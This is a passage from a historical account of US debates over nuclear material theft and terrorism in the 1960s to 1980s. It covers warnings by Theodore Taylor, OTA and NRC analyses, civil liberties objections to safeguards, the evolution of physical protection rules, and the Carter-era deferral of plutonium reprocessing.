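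Roberta Wohlstetter, known for her history of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, objected that terrorists with ordinary political aims would not necessarily show restraint. She cited the 1972 attack at Lod airport in Israel, in which Japanese Red Army gunmen killed 25 people. She called it "a careless slaughter of innocents" and a possible omen of the random killing that a nuclear weapon would bring. The attack shows that some terrorists did not care whom they killed, but it is weaker evidence that they wanted to kill thousands, because its toll, though high for the period, was well within the range Jenkins had described. OTA accepted that nobody could rule out "a large-scale Lod", but thought one unlikely given the record so far.

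A wish to limit deaths also did not rule out using a nuclear bomb. OTA pointed out that a group could set one off at an important site when hardly anyone was there. This would stun the world without a massacre, so most of Jenkins's political reasons against mass murder would not apply. His practical reasons for preferring a hoax would remain, because the group would still have to steal the material and build the device. But the fear that made a hoax attractive would also make a real explosion more impressive.

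Finally, terrorists copied tactics that won publicity, and both Jenkins and OTA thought a second nuclear incident would be more likely than the first, especially if the first succeeded. A first attack would show that it could be done and perhaps what a government would concede. Officials took the possibility of imitation seriously even in a case as minor as Wilmington. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Information Notice No. 79-02, Attempted Extortion* (1979), sent to every licensed fuel plant the day after Dale's arrest, warned that his attempt might provoke others to try the same thing.

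## How officials, industry, critics and the press responded

Taylor took his worry to officials first. According to *I am searching for the truth as long as I can*, a tribute posted on the Shostack + Friends blog after his death, he warned privately in 1966 about groups with no clear tie to a government. He thought they were more likely to use a few hidden nuclear explosives in the near future than a nation was to use nuclear weapons openly in war. He added that the threat of retaliation gave no protection.

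He left government that year. *Declaration of Dr. Theodore B. Taylor*, a sworn statement for a later case about a university reactor, describes his work afterward as independent consulting on safeguards and energy for the AEC and others. He spent part of the late 1960s in Vienna, studying the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards and sending the AEC progress reports. The AEC was evidently willing to hear him, but its first physical protection standards took effect only in 1970, and GAO still found them vague in 1973.

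Public discussion of nuclear terrorism seems to have begun before McPhee's New Yorker profile of Taylor, though the tribute credits the profile with raising the subject in public for the first time. Sheff writes that Taylor argued his case publicly from 1966, and Taylor recalled that Richard Rovere had disclosed the possibility in an earlier New Yorker article about the Vietnam War. McPhee's profile gave the warning a much larger audience.

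McPhee reports in *The Curve of Binding Energy* that only a small proportion of nuclear professionals shared Taylor's sense of urgency. Most saw little to worry about because they thought almost nobody could make a bomb without repeating the wartime Manhattan Project. Their disagreement was part of the reason Taylor wanted to reach the public. He hoped to show people that the problem was immediate while revealing only what was readily available in print.

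### Could the warning inspire the crime?

A public warning about theft also spreads the idea of theft. Taylor's rule of using only published facts does not fully answer this objection, because gathering and organizing scattered facts saves the next reader a lot of work. Publicity could also make nuclear threats more attractive even if it conveyed no new information. In *The Non-State Adversary*, OTA suggested that a violent group might choose nuclear means over easier ones because it understood how much the public feared them.

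Supporters of publicity argued that private advice had produced little and that the basic physics was already public. Officials who considered the danger remote had no strong reason to spend money on it, and voters and members of Congress could not press them about a problem they had never heard of.

A similar dispute arose over plant security. In February 1976 NRC staff held an open meeting with the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), then asked the NRDC not to release the transcript, which covered how the staff judged whether safeguards were adequate. Before the NRDC could answer, the commissioners independently decided to release it, as Tamplin and Cochran told Congress that month. Congress had already leaned towards openness. The House Committee on Interior and Insular Affairs' *Oversight Hearings on Nuclear Energy* (1975) includes tables of the plutonium and highly enriched uranium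 at commercial plants, as well as an item on an MIT student's bomb design.

Neither side could prove its case. At least one hoaxer, the Orlando student of 1970, had the idea four years before the two books of 1974, and by 1977 OTA still knew of no attempt to get material for a bomb. The publicity may have encouraged some later hoaxes. But Tamplin and Cochran credit the critical reports of 1973 and 1974 with prodding the AEC to tighten its rules, which was much of the reason for publishing them.

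### What the press made of it

Willrich and Taylor had attached conditions to their claim that even one person might be able to build a bomb. Time's 1974 review of McPhee, *Bombs in Gilead?*, dropped most of them, summarizing the thesis as that "one fairly skilled technician" could do it "right now" with "easily stolen" uranium or plutonium. The claim about theft followed McPhee, who wrote that Taylor had shown him how "comparatively easy" stealing the material would be. GAO had also found poor security at two of the three plants it visited. But nobody had shown that a thief could easily get away with enough material for a bomb.

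Kirkus Reviews opened its review of McPhee's book with a forecast, from someone McPhee does not name, that a nuclear explosion would "kill a lot of people" every four or five years. The reviewer said McPhee presented this as a common view among those involved. That claim is hard to reconcile with the book's opening, where McPhee reports that most professionals think there is little to worry about.

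The press gave real incidents less attention than hypothetical bombs. OTA found that only a few of the bombings, break-ins and thefts at nuclear sites around the world had made international news. Most of the incidents were minor, so editors may have been right to pass over them.

Reporters also uncovered things that officials had not announced. In February 1976 Barbara Newman of National Public Radio found that workers handling bomb-grade uranium at the plant in Erwin, Tennessee, were on an "honor system", and nobody searched them when they left the areas where it was kept. The Washington Star carried the story, and Tamplin and Cochran repeated it to Congress within days. The same month U.S. News & World Report quoted Charles Brennan, a former assistant director of the FBI who had advised the NRC, as saying "The safeguards are a joke". The findings of the joint NRC and ERDA review that July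 were more mixed.

### The AEC and the NRC

The AEC's public position was that the problem was real and that it could solve it. Speth, Tamplin and Cochran (1974), in *The Plutonium Decision*, quote the main passage from its draft environmental statement in order to attack it. The AEC conceded that current safeguards would not keep the risk of theft low enough once recycle began. It listed six kinds of improvement, including:

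- fuel fabrication plants next to reprocessing plants, to cut down on shipments;
- massive shipping containers and armed escorts;
- security clearances for workers and perhaps a federal guard force;
- "spiked" plutonium, with highly radioactive material added to make it harder to steal and use.

The AEC had "a high degree of confidence" that some combination of these would be enough, and recommended going ahead.

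Some officials were less sure. Clarence Larson, a former AEC commissioner, expected the first successful thefts to create a black market and feared it would then grow extremely fast. The director of the AEC's safeguards office said the industry had "a long way to go" before it could measure its material properly. Builder, at the NRC, had expressed his worry in his January 1976 memorandum.

His staff sounded calmer at the February meeting. They asked the NRDC for evidence that attackers would carry anything heavier than small arms. Cochran answered that Patty Hearst, the newspaper heiress who had joined her radical kidnappers, was certainly much better armed.

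### Congress

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC, had long dominated nuclear policy in Congress. In April 1975 a House subcommittee outside its control opened four days of hearings on nuclear power. The subcommittee's chairman, Morris Udall of Arizona, said he shared many of the critics' concerns, including the diversion of material to weapons "by governments or terrorist groups". He also saw a strong case for nuclear power, since oil and coal had serious drawbacks too, and he suspected the right policy lay between stopping all development and carrying on as before. Alan Steelman, a Texas Republican on the subcommittee, went further, writing that the need for energy must "take a back seat" until the government had fully answered questions about safety and reliability.

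Members of Congress took the alarm about theft seriously, but in 1975 it was not their main worry about nuclear power. Theft was one of eight subjects at the subcommittee's hearings and came up on the last morning, when Taylor and Speth testified along with Victor Gilinsky, then an NRC commissioner. That session fills about 60 of the roughly 900 printed pages, compared with more than 340 for the morning on reactor safety, although one reprinted report accounts for most of those 340. William Anders, the NRC's chairman, spent much of his prepared statement on reactor licensing. He mentioned safeguards among the matters Congress had asked the new agency to address, and said the agency would like to "get ahead of" them.

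### The industry

Nuclear companies resisted stricter rules when the AEC proposed them in February 1973. Speth, Tamplin and Cochran (1974), in *Plutonium Recycle*, call the opposition "vociferous" and the new rules modest, but they were hostile to the industry. The companies' complaint to the AEC that the threat was ill-defined had some basis.

The industry saw reprocessing partly as a way to deal with spent fuel. A. E. Schubert, president of the company building a reprocessing plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, brought charts to the 1975 hearings showing how many reactors were likely to run out of room for their spent fuel.

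In 1981, Wolf attended a San Francisco meeting of the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management, the professional society for safeguards specialists. The participants generally agreed that the antinuclear movement had made the industry a victim of "emotional tactics", especially by linking nuclear power with atomic warfare. One panel gave advice on shaping public attitudes. Several people grumbled when L. D. Y. Ong, an NRC policy analyst who sympathized with the industry, opened his talk with slides of mushroom clouds.

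The complaint was fair when critics implied that a power reactor or its ordinary fuel could explode like a bomb. It was a much weaker answer to Taylor, who worried about separated plutonium. Ong also warned the specialists not to take too much comfort from their record. He thought the lack of thefts from the weapons program might be due more to a lack of serious attempts than to strong defences.

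### Opponents of plutonium fuel

The NRDC used the risk of theft to argue against plutonium recycling altogether. Speth and colleagues argued that theft would remain unlikely as long as the plutonium stayed in the spent fuel. They allowed that an adequate system for preventing theft might be possible in theory, but doubted that anyone would accept it in practice, because it would have to work worldwide, the industry would resist it, and experience so far was discouraging. They also objected that the AEC's proposals were preliminary, that some needed new laws, and that the industry's plans ignored even the first proposal, which was to put the plants together. Both versions of their case discuss the cancer risk from inhaled plutonium before they discuss theft.

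In early 1976, after obtaining Builder's memorandum, the NRDC petitioned the NRC for emergency action. It urged the commission to consider putting the US Marshals Service in charge of security for bomb material at private plants, and halting all shipments not essential to national defense. Most of these plants made fuel for naval reactors, so the measures would have cost the electricity industry very little. The petition is therefore a sign that the NRDC was worried about theft itself, as well as using it as an argument against plutonium fuel.

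Tamplin and Cochran asked officials how many thefts, blackmail threats and illicit explosions per decade they meant by an "acceptably low" risk. Neither the NRC nor the critics had a reliable way to calculate such a number, and the critics seemed to consider any number above zero too high.

Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate, testified right after Anders at the 1975 hearings, and Udall tried to give the two men equal time. In January 1976 Nader's organization, Public Citizen, obtained counts from the NRC and ERDA of threats and violent acts since 1969: 99 against licensed nuclear facilities, 76 against unlicensed ones, and 28 involving nuclear materials. Tamplin and Cochran of the NRDC presented these totals as a reason to take theft and terrorism seriously. Most incidents on the government's list were only bomb threats, so the totals were weaker evidence than they looked.

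### Better safeguards without giving up reactors

Willrich thought the government should fix safeguards but did not ask it to abandon nuclear power. His May 1975 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, which Drollette summarizes, quoted an AEC report that predicted American "urban terrorist groups" with the knowledge to build a weapon and the ability to attack plants and shipments. In a letter that December, Forrest Frank agreed that safeguards might fail, "however remote" the possibility. Frank recalled that governments had dealt with aircraft hijackings only after several years and hundreds of casualties. He hoped they would not need a nuclear theft to take this danger seriously.

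This reasoning does not depend on a high probability of attack or on any particular opinion of reactors. Willrich and the NRDC agreed that current protection was poor and that a theft could be disastrous. They disagreed mainly about whether a large plutonium industry could be made secure enough in practice, and what sacrifices that would require. The critics increasingly counted civil liberties among those sacrifices.

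### The civil liberties objection

In December 1974 the magazine Environmental Action ran an article titled *Plutonium recycle or civil liberties?* (1974), with the answer "We can't have both". Ayres made the fullest argument the next spring in *Policing Plutonium* (1975), published in a Harvard law journal. He accepted that existing safeguards had not seriously threatened anyone's freedom. But the AEC and its critics agreed that recycling plutonium would require stronger safeguards, and he asked what those would involve.

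Ayres began with the workers who handled bomb material. In 1974 Congress had let the AEC investigate their "character, associations, and loyalty", and he feared that employers would use such checks against dissenters. At Kerr-McGee's plutonium plant in Oklahoma, workers had to take lie detector tests. The examiners asked whether they belonged to the union, had talked to reporters, had taken part in antinuclear activities or had had an affair with a colleague. The company moved those who refused the test to menial jobs. Ayres also doubted that such checks would catch a determined infiltrator, who would take care to look innocent.

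Ayres then turned to the surveillance of people outside the plants. The Rosenbaum Report had called intelligence one of the most important defences, and the infiltration of suspect groups the most important part of it. The courts put almost no limits on informers. Wiretaps usually needed a warrant, but judges had refused none of 816 applications in 1971 and five of 860 in 1972. A federal trial court had approved taps without a warrant on the Jewish Defense League, an American group, because its activities might provoke the Soviet Union. Ayres thought the same reasoning would cover most plots to steal plutonium.

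Ayres expected the worst measures to follow a theft. Plutonium in a closed container is hard to detect from a distance, so the police would have to search buildings and cars by hand. The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant for a particular place, but in *Camara v. Municipal Court* the Supreme Court had weighed the public need against the intrusion and let housing inspectors get warrants for whole areas. Ayres expected the same reasoning to justify almost any search if a city were at stake. The government might also impose curfews and martial law. The Supreme Court had ruled after the Civil War, and again in 1946, that the army may not try civilians where the ordinary courts are open, but Ayres was not sure that judges would uphold this rule during a nuclear threat. If the deadline were only hours away, he expected blind searches and brutal interrogations that would "approach the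 establishment of tyranny".

Ayres concluded that the country had to weigh the harm to civil liberties before it allowed plutonium recycle. Once plutonium was in circulation, each of these measures would seem reasonable in an emergency, and no judge would want to be responsible for the loss of a city. He argued that the National Environmental Policy Act already required the AEC to consider this harm in its environmental statement, which did not mention civil liberties. He admitted that this legal argument was novel. If it failed, he wanted Congress to forbid recycle until the AEC had produced such a review.

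Much of this was prediction, and judges did not always give way as he expected. In June 1975 a federal appeals court reversed the ruling on the Jewish Defense League. After the Wilmington theft, the FBI recovered the uranium without martial law, although the stakes were far lower. The argument about timing is stronger because it does not depend on any single court case. It rests only on the assumption that frightened governments and judges give up more than calm ones.

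#### OTA's three positions

By 1977 OTA could sort the debate into three positions:

| Position | Main argument | Weakness that OTA saw |
|---|---|---|
| Reject plutonium fuel | The public would demand near-perfect security, which would mean sweeping surveillance | Better plant design could remove much of the need for surveillance |
| Go ahead with strong safeguards | Operators had protected such material for decades, and workers could choose other jobs | Unaccounted-for material left that success unproven, and a town with one big employer offers little choice |
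| Go ahead, but accept a small risk of theft | The country could refuse the most intrusive methods and lose only a little security | Security officers tend to seek tighter measures, and an outraged public might drop the limits after a theft |

Supporters of the second position compared plutonium plants with dams, reservoirs and subways, which stayed open even though terrorists might attack them. Supporters of the third position wanted explicit rules. OTA quotes a report to the NRC by three lawyers, Timothy Dyk, Daniel Marcus and William Kolasky, who proposed a "least restrictive alternative" test. For each security problem, the NRC would compare possible solutions by how much they intruded on people, how often, and on whom. It would also consider how likely each measure was to be used, and whether the same intrusion would happen anyway.

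The industry's lower forecasts weakened part of the objection. OTA noted that with the smaller workforce now expected, fewer people would face full investigations than already did in the defense industry and other sensitive work. The smaller workforce did not address the fear of mass searches, because a single theft could set them off. Giving up plutonium would not have removed the problem entirely either. In March 1977 the NRC proposed clearances for about 6,000 employees at ordinary power reactors, mainly to guard against sabotage.

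#### Was anyone already watching the critics?

Tamplin and Cochran told Congress about a report that the Texas state police were keeping files on opponents of nuclear power, supposedly to identify possible terrorists. *Nukes and Civil Liberties* (1977), an article in the radical newspaper Fifth Estate, drew on research by an antinuclear newsletter that had searched for such cases. The article also described a Baltimore police unit that had photographed and sometimes infiltrated citizens' organizations, including groups fighting the Calvert Cliffs nuclear plant.

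These sources were partisan, and the Baltimore unit also watched black officials, clergymen and people protesting against electricity prices. The case is therefore better evidence that the police spied on dissenters in general than that nuclear security caused the spying. It does support Ayres's fear about where new surveillance powers might lead.

The argument continued after President Carter deferred reprocessing. In one issue of a New York University law review, Diamond (1981), a Newsday reporter, wrote that nuclear security rules had raised "far-reaching civil liberties questions", and *The Setting* (1981) called the industry's need for security "inherently hostile" to the American tradition of civil liberties. Barton (1981), who had studied the subject in 1975, returned to it in a paper on emergencies that covered both accidents and terrorism.

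### Did views of the danger follow views of nuclear power?

OTA concluded that the civil liberties arguments tended to "reinforce the existing orientations" of each side. It had drawn its three positions from public statements by industry, officials, experts and campaigners, so its conclusion was an informed judgement about advocates rather than a measurement of public opinion.

*Principal Hazards of Nuclear Power and its Alternatives* (Cochran, 1976), presented at a symposium in Louisiana, describes how the opponents' case changed. In the 1960s and early 1970s, the debate was about routine releases of radioactivity. Regulators then cut the permitted releases so far that hardly anyone still thought the issue worth their time. The debate shifted to theft, catastrophic accidents and waste, and Cochran still found nuclear power unacceptable. A supporter of the industry could take this as proof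 that the critics would always find another objection, but Cochran argued that engineers could fix routine releases, whereas he saw no technical remedy for diversion. In the meantime, the AEC had also proposed recycling plutonium, which gave people a new reason to worry about theft whatever they thought of reactors.

Several of the people who worried most about nuclear theft did not oppose nuclear power. Taylor had helped design a research reactor, Larson had been an AEC commissioner, Higinbotham worked on safeguards at a government laboratory, and Builder regulated nuclear plants. Udall thought the country might not be able to do without nuclear power. These examples do not show how common such concern was among people who accepted nuclear power.

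OTA also found more agreement between supporters and opponents of nuclear power than their rhetoric suggested. Both accepted that recycle would require high security, and that no technology could remove the need for measures that raised civil liberties issues. People's opinion of nuclear power therefore seems to have affected their view of safeguards more than their view of the threat. Supporters tended to think that safeguards could work without unacceptable drawbacks, and opponents tended to disagree.

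Polls and petitions are little help in checking this, because an engineer who signed a petition for or against reactors was not necessarily taking a position on theft. Cochran mentions a "proliferation of petitions, polls, and statements" supposedly showing what scientists and engineers thought of nuclear power, and describes both sides as recruiting allies for a political campaign. The industry's supporters courted engineering societies, trade unions and women's groups, while opponents had the National Council of Churches and the citizens' lobby Common Cause.

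The largest test of public opinion was a California ballot measure in June 1976 that would have restricted nuclear plants. Voters rejected it by about two to one. The measure dealt mainly with accident liability, reactor safety and waste, so a Californian could have voted against it and still wanted plutonium to be much better protected.

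## How the rules and plutonium policy changed

Between 1970 and 1980 the government repeatedly tightened the rules for guarding bomb material, and in 1977 it stopped the industry that would have separated most of the new plutonium. The fear of theft explains the tighter rules fairly well, but it was only one cause of the plutonium decision, and probably not the main one.

### The first rules, 1970

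Before 1970, a licensee's duties were mostly clerical. *Safeguards Requirements Applicable to AEC Licensees* (Bloom, 1968) lists records of receipts, transfers and inventories, regular reports to the AEC, and prompt notice of any theft or loss "other than normal operating losses". Under that exception, a plant like NUMEC's could attribute a great deal of missing uranium to normal operations.

In January 1969 the AEC asked Congress to increase the penalties for diverting nuclear material and to make life imprisonment the maximum penalty for certain offenses, according to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's 1969 hearings.

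The rules that took effect in July 1970 were the first to set general standards for locks, buildings and patrols. As GAO summarizes them, staff could use the material only in a protected area where an authorized person controlled access. When not using it, they had to keep it in a locked security container or a locked building of stone, brick, concrete, steel or something comparable. The company could choose between alarms and a patrol at least every four hours. The AEC could add conditions to individual licenses, and by June 1973 it had done so for five companies.

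### The upgrade of November 1973

The AEC's own task force had urged stronger protection in 1971. The AEC proposed new rules on 1 February 1973 and published the final versions on 6 November in the Federal Register (1973).

The 1970 rules had listed a few precautions for plants. The new rules required a system that combined barriers and alarms to give early warning of an attack, armed guards to deter it, and arrangements for the police to help fight it off. By 7 January 1974 each plant had to send the AEC a security plan that explained how it would meet the rules and test its defences. The company could not weaken the plan without permission.

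Some of the new wording seems meant to address the weak fences, locks and alarms that GAO's auditors had found in 1972. A fence had to be at least eight feet high, including its barbed wire. A lock on a building had to be about as good as a six-tumbler cylinder lock, and an alarm had to alert the guards by both sight and sound. But the definition of an acceptable wall still included steel without giving a thickness, so the thin-walled shed the auditors took apart might have passed.

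The rules now required a search of every person, package and vehicle leaving an area that held bomb material. Guards also had to search packages that people carried in by hand. The AEC had proposed searching every vehicle on the way in, but a thorough search could mean dismantling the vehicle, so it required an escort for drivers instead. Employees with an AEC security clearance faced only random searches on entry. The commission also concluded that very dilute uranium scrap could stay outdoors inside a fence, because a thief would have to carry off about 160 large drums to collect a significant amount.

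The transport rules required a truck carrying a significant quantity to have two people on board and a radiotelephone. It also needed either at least two armed guards in a second vehicle or a special design that resisted entry and let the crew immobilize the truck. The crew had to call in every two hours, and if no call came, the company had to alert the police and the AEC immediately. The truck's roof had to carry numbers or letters large enough to read from an aircraft 1,000 feet up. Trains needed two guards, and passenger aircraft could not carry more than a very small amount without special approval.

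The industry had fought the proposals, and the AEC gave way on several points. It allowed up to five hours between calls where telephone coverage was poor. It dropped the requirement for direct routes and, citing cost, let a single driver make trips of under an hour with an escort. It also added requirements, including armed monitors wherever shipments changed hands. The main structure survived, so the companies' opposition seems to have affected the details more than the policy.

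The AEC proposed these rules more than a year before *Nuclear Theft* and McPhee's book came out, so neither book can have prompted them. The task force's advice, GAO's visits and the murder of Israeli athletes at the 1972 Olympics all came early enough to have influenced them. Taylor's private warnings did too, though nothing shows how much effect they had.

### A separate regulator

Theft was a minor reason for Congress's decision to abolish the AEC in 1974. Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, trace the decision to years of disputes about reactor safety, radiation and waste. Critics said that having the AEC both promote and regulate nuclear power was like letting "the fox guard the henhouse". People had suggested separate agencies since the 1950s, but the idea became urgent only after the oil embargo, when President Nixon, who wanted more reactors,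 asked for an agency that could concentrate on licensing nuclear plants and presumably license them faster.

The AEC had divided responsibility for safeguarding licensees' and contractors' material between two officials, an arrangement GAO had criticized. After the reorganization, responsibility was still divided, now between the NRC and ERDA. This allowed the differences in background checks and guards' powers that GAO found in 1977.

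The new regulator did give safeguards more attention. Walker and Wellock report that they were a particular concern in the NRC's first months. They attribute the stricter rules of the AEC and NRC to the wave of terrorism and to experts' well-publicized warnings that a bomb was not very hard to make. Their official history, which covers the subject in a few paragraphs, supports the view that the alarm affected the rules, but it does not separate Taylor's influence from that of the Munich attack.

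Congress had also asked whether the country needed a federal security force for nuclear material. The NRC answered in August 1976 that it did not, because the guards' training and motivation mattered much more than who employed them.

### A higher threat level

The NRC's 1976 review tested plants against at most three armed outsiders and one employee. The agency then decided to require more. By mid-1977 its staff were preparing for "determined, violent assaults by small groups" with automatic weapons and explosives, possibly with help from an insider. Plants would also have to stop conspiracies among employees, so they could not rely on one trusted person as the only safeguard.

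The NRC called such a description a "design basis threat". It is like the flood a dam must be built to survive, even though the engineer does not predict one of that size. A rule for power reactors already contained one of these threats, and the NRC's "upgrade rule" extended the approach to plants and shipments with significant amounts of bomb material.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed the upgrade rule in July 1977 and revised it in August 1978 after public comments. In March 1979 its staff sent the commissioners a nearly final text. The older rules had mostly listed the equipment and guards a company needed. The new rule began with what the protection had to achieve, and used required features and a model system to show how. In 1973 a truck needed an escort of only two armed guards. The 1978 proposal called for nine, which the 1979 text reduced to seven because the staff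 thought seven could do the job with lower labour costs.

Companies still objected to the threat statement. The staff replied that the number of attackers mattered less than their ability, since a disorganized mob of fifty was a very different problem from a few well-trained people. This was reasonable but did not fully answer the old complaint that the threat was too vague. The NRC tried to address that complaint by issuing detailed guidance, and delayed the rule's effective date so companies could comment on the guidance first.

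There was also an argument over the word "high" in the proposed rule, which called for "high assurance" of protection. In March 1979 the staff changed this to "reasonable assurance", the standard for reactor safety. They said the change would not affect what the NRC required. In July they proposed a compromise that made high assurance an objective, and the commission adopted the rule that November. A later edition of the regulations, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Part 73—Physical Protection of Plants and Materials*, still includes a general performance objective.

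#### Clearances for employees

The upgrade rule also relied on an NRC clearance program that was not ready. Its limits on insiders assumed that the NRC or the Department of Energy had cleared anyone who could enter sensitive areas alone. Until the NRC program was in place, some companies would have to escort their own staff.

In November 1980, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued clearance rules for people with access to bomb material, more than six years after Congress had authorized them. Until then, private employers largely decided whom to trust with unclassified bomb material. The NRC's 1977 proposal raised civil liberties objections serious enough to need a hearing board, which reported in April 1979. The board also heard a disagreement about criminal records. The NRC had contended that the law kept local utilities from getting them, but the utilities assured the board that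 they could.

### Sabotage and the criminal law

The amendments of June 1980 filled gaps in federal law, including one on sabotage, that had little to do with stolen plutonium. Wolf traces them to incidents such as one in May 1979, when two trainee operators poured a caustic substance on fuel rods at the Surry power station in Virginia. Federal law then made sabotage of a nuclear plant a crime only if prosecutors could prove an intent to obstruct the national defense. Virginia prosecuted the two men under a state law against damaging part of the electrical grid, and they received two years in jail, but only a handful of states had such a law.

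In November 1979 the NRC confirmed that workers building a reactor in Texas had threatened quality-control inspectors who complained about poor work. No law then prohibited interfering with nuclear inspectors, including those who checked security. The amendments made it a federal offense to sabotage a reactor or interfere with an inspector.

The penalty for theft stayed the same. Ong, the NRC policy analyst, pointed out that a bank robber could get 20 years in federal prison, but someone who stole material for a bomb would probably get no more than 10. A life sentence required proof that the thief meant to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. Nobody had ever stood trial under these provisions.

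### Were the measures excessive or misdirected?

Ong thought theft was possible, but he complained that the government kept buying complicated protective systems without asking "what it buys us in the real world". Tougher sentences would cost almost nothing, and he thought potential thieves should at least know about them. Security officials at the weapons plants answered that their job was to prevent a theft, and that armed guards deterred people better than a prison term. Penalties would probably matter more to an employee like Dale, who wanted money and had a life to go back to, than to a terrorist prepared to die.

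Electricity companies had a different complaint. Robert Uhrig worked for Florida Power & Light, whose Turkey Point plant had dealt with a hoax bomb in 1978. In *Domestic Safeguards in the Nuclear Industry*, Uhrig (1979) argued that the NRC had no adequate legal basis for expecting private companies to defend reactors with deadly force, and that the rules were vague about when guards could arrest, hold or chase an intruder. GAO had raised a similar problem in 1977, so this objection did not come only from companies that wanted to save money.

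There is little evidence that the rules cost too much. In the second round of comments on the upgrade rule, companies called it too expensive but gave no details, according to the NRC's staff, even though a high estimate would have helped their case. The staff, which had an interest in a low estimate, put the fees for reviewing the new security plans at $108,000 for the whole industry, or about $8,300 per licensee. That figure leaves out the main expense, the guards and equipment.

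Blair and Brewer wrote in 1977 that policy and research had concentrated "almost exclusively" on terrorists who made a bomb from stolen material, and that this defined the problem too narrowly. They may have been right about the research, but the regulations were somewhat broader. The 1973 rules also covered sabotage of plants, and the NRC later issued separate security requirements for reactors. Still, much of the detail in the transport rules and the upgrade rule concerns theft of material.

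### The review of plutonium fuel

As these rules developed, the government still had to decide whether to allow commercial plutonium fuel, which would be a blend of plutonium oxide and uranium oxide called "mixed oxide". The draft Generic Environmental Statement on Mixed Oxide Fuel (GESMO), issued in August 1974, recommended going ahead.

The president's Council on Environmental Quality and other commenters were dissatisfied with the draft's treatment of safeguards. According to its full report, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave its provisional views in May 1975 and then divided the work. One group finished the study of health, safety and the environment, and in October 1975 another began a new supplement on safeguards. The NRC postponed the overall comparison of costs and benefits until the supplement was ready.

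The first study appeared in August 1976 and was favourable to the industry. It found that recycling would make little difference to reactor safety or public health, would make uranium supplies last longer, and would probably save money overall, though the savings were uncertain. If these had been the only questions, the NRC could have moved towards a decision that autumn.

#### Ford and Carter

President Ford intervened first. On 28 October 1976, in the last week of his election campaign against Jimmy Carter, he said that the United States should no longer regard reprocessing as necessary and inevitable, and that it should go ahead only if there was sound reason to believe that the world could overcome the risk of nuclear weapons spreading. Until then, the government had treated recycling as the normal future of nuclear power and had mostly argued about how to safeguard it.

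Carter went further on 7 April 1977, when he deferred commercial reprocessing and recycling indefinitely. The nearly complete plant at Barnwell, South Carolina, would receive no federal encouragement or money. Carter also wanted to redesign the breeder program and postpone commercial breeders. He hoped other countries would reconsider plutonium fuel if the United States gave it up, but he did not claim the right to stop those that depended on it.

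The NRC was legally independent, so it did not have to end its review just because the president had changed policy. It asked for public comments and the administration's views, then ended the GESMO proceedings in December 1977. It also stopped work on pending license applications that depended on recycling. Companies could still own reactors, but they had no way to get the licenses needed for a plutonium fuel industry.

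#### The safeguards study that came too late

In May 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff published the unfinished supplement as a technical report, *Safeguarding a Domestic Mixed Oxide Industry Against a Hypothetical Subnational Threat* (1978). The commissioners had not approved its conclusions, but the report is the fullest official answer to the critics' claim that nobody could make such an industry secure.

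The staff expected about 20 new plants by 2000, holding some 77 metric tons of plutonium, compared with about one ton at licensed plants when they wrote. They also expected the industry to make around 2,400 shipments a year. They accepted that a group with the necessary skills could exist and that a successful theft could cause thousands of casualties. They still concluded that the industry could protect its plutonium well enough, mostly under existing regulations and improvements the NRC was already planning.

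Their model system put three kinds of sensor between two fences, searched everyone who left a plutonium area, and sent each shipment with six to 12 armed guards and drivers, depending on the route. It would have cost, in millions of 1975 dollars for the year 2000:

| Part of the industry | Capital cost | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reprocessing plants | 35.8 | 30.8 |
| Fuel fabrication and assembly plants | 52.9 | 69.8 |
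| Transport | 51.7 | 35.8 |
| Fresh plutonium fuel at reactors | 16.6 | 3.0 |
| Extra regulation | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Total | 158.8 | 141.1 |

The yearly total was about 7 percent of the industry's projected operating costs, but only about 0.2 percent of what customers would pay for electricity from plutonium fuel. Further measures might raise the total to $200 million a year. Among those the staff considered, mixing plutonium with uranium before shipping would cost $30 million to $50 million a year and give the police more time to recover a stolen load. Putting reprocessing and fuel plants on one site, as the AEC had suggested, might save a little money, but a breakdown at one plant could halt work at another. Flying the pure oxide between plants would add only about $2.3 million a year to transport costs. The staff saw no clear benefit from giving guards automatic weapons.

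These figures count against the claim that safeguards would make plutonium fuel unaffordable, but they are less convincing as proof that the system would work. The staff said they had not designed it around any specific threat, and they called the country's experience in protecting bomb material "highly successful". In 1976, however, the NRC's own reviewers had found nearly half the sites they visited inadequate. The staff pointed out that new plants would be easier to defend than old ones, but nobody had yet tested the model system on a real plant of the planned size.

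The study was also limited to theft from American plants. It explicitly excluded the effect that an American plutonium industry might have on the spread of weapons to other countries, which was the question that had decided Carter's policy. He could therefore have accepted every finding in the study and still deferred reprocessing.

### Protection abroad

American rules could not protect plutonium abroad, and other governments were building their own reprocessing plants. The International Atomic Energy Agency published non-binding recommendations on physical protection in 1972 and issued a revised version, INFCIRC/225, in 1975. The recommendations divided nuclear material into three categories by how useful it would be to a thief and advised stricter protection for the more dangerous ones.

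The United States adopted part of this scheme. It already had rules for the most sensitive material, so in 1978 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a separate rule for the two lower categories. After receiving comments, the NRC narrowed some of the requirements. For example, staff at places holding moderately sensitive material would randomly search items going out but not those coming in, because the rule was meant to prevent theft, not sabotage.

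The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a binding agreement, opened for signature on 3 March 1980. Before it, no general treaty obliged a government to guard plutonium crossing its territory or to prosecute someone who had stolen it elsewhere. Countries that joined had to protect civilian nuclear material during international transport, make it a serious crime to steal this material or threaten to misuse it, and prosecute or extradite suspects. They also agreed to help each other recover stolen material.

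The convention's protection standards covered only international shipments, and each country still decided how to guard its own plants. The convention took effect only in 1987, and governments did not agree to extend the standards to domestic facilities until 2005. The fear of theft clearly led to the convention, but the duties it imposed were much weaker than those the NRC imposed in the United States.

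### What caused the changes?

The case that the theft alarm changed policy is strongest for the physical protection rules. The new rules were aimed at theft and sabotage, auditors had shown that the old ones were inadequate, and no rival explanation accounts for armed escorts or exit searches. But Taylor was only one source of the alarm. A loss at a private plant started the process in 1966, years before most people had heard of him, and international terrorism made the danger easier to take seriously.

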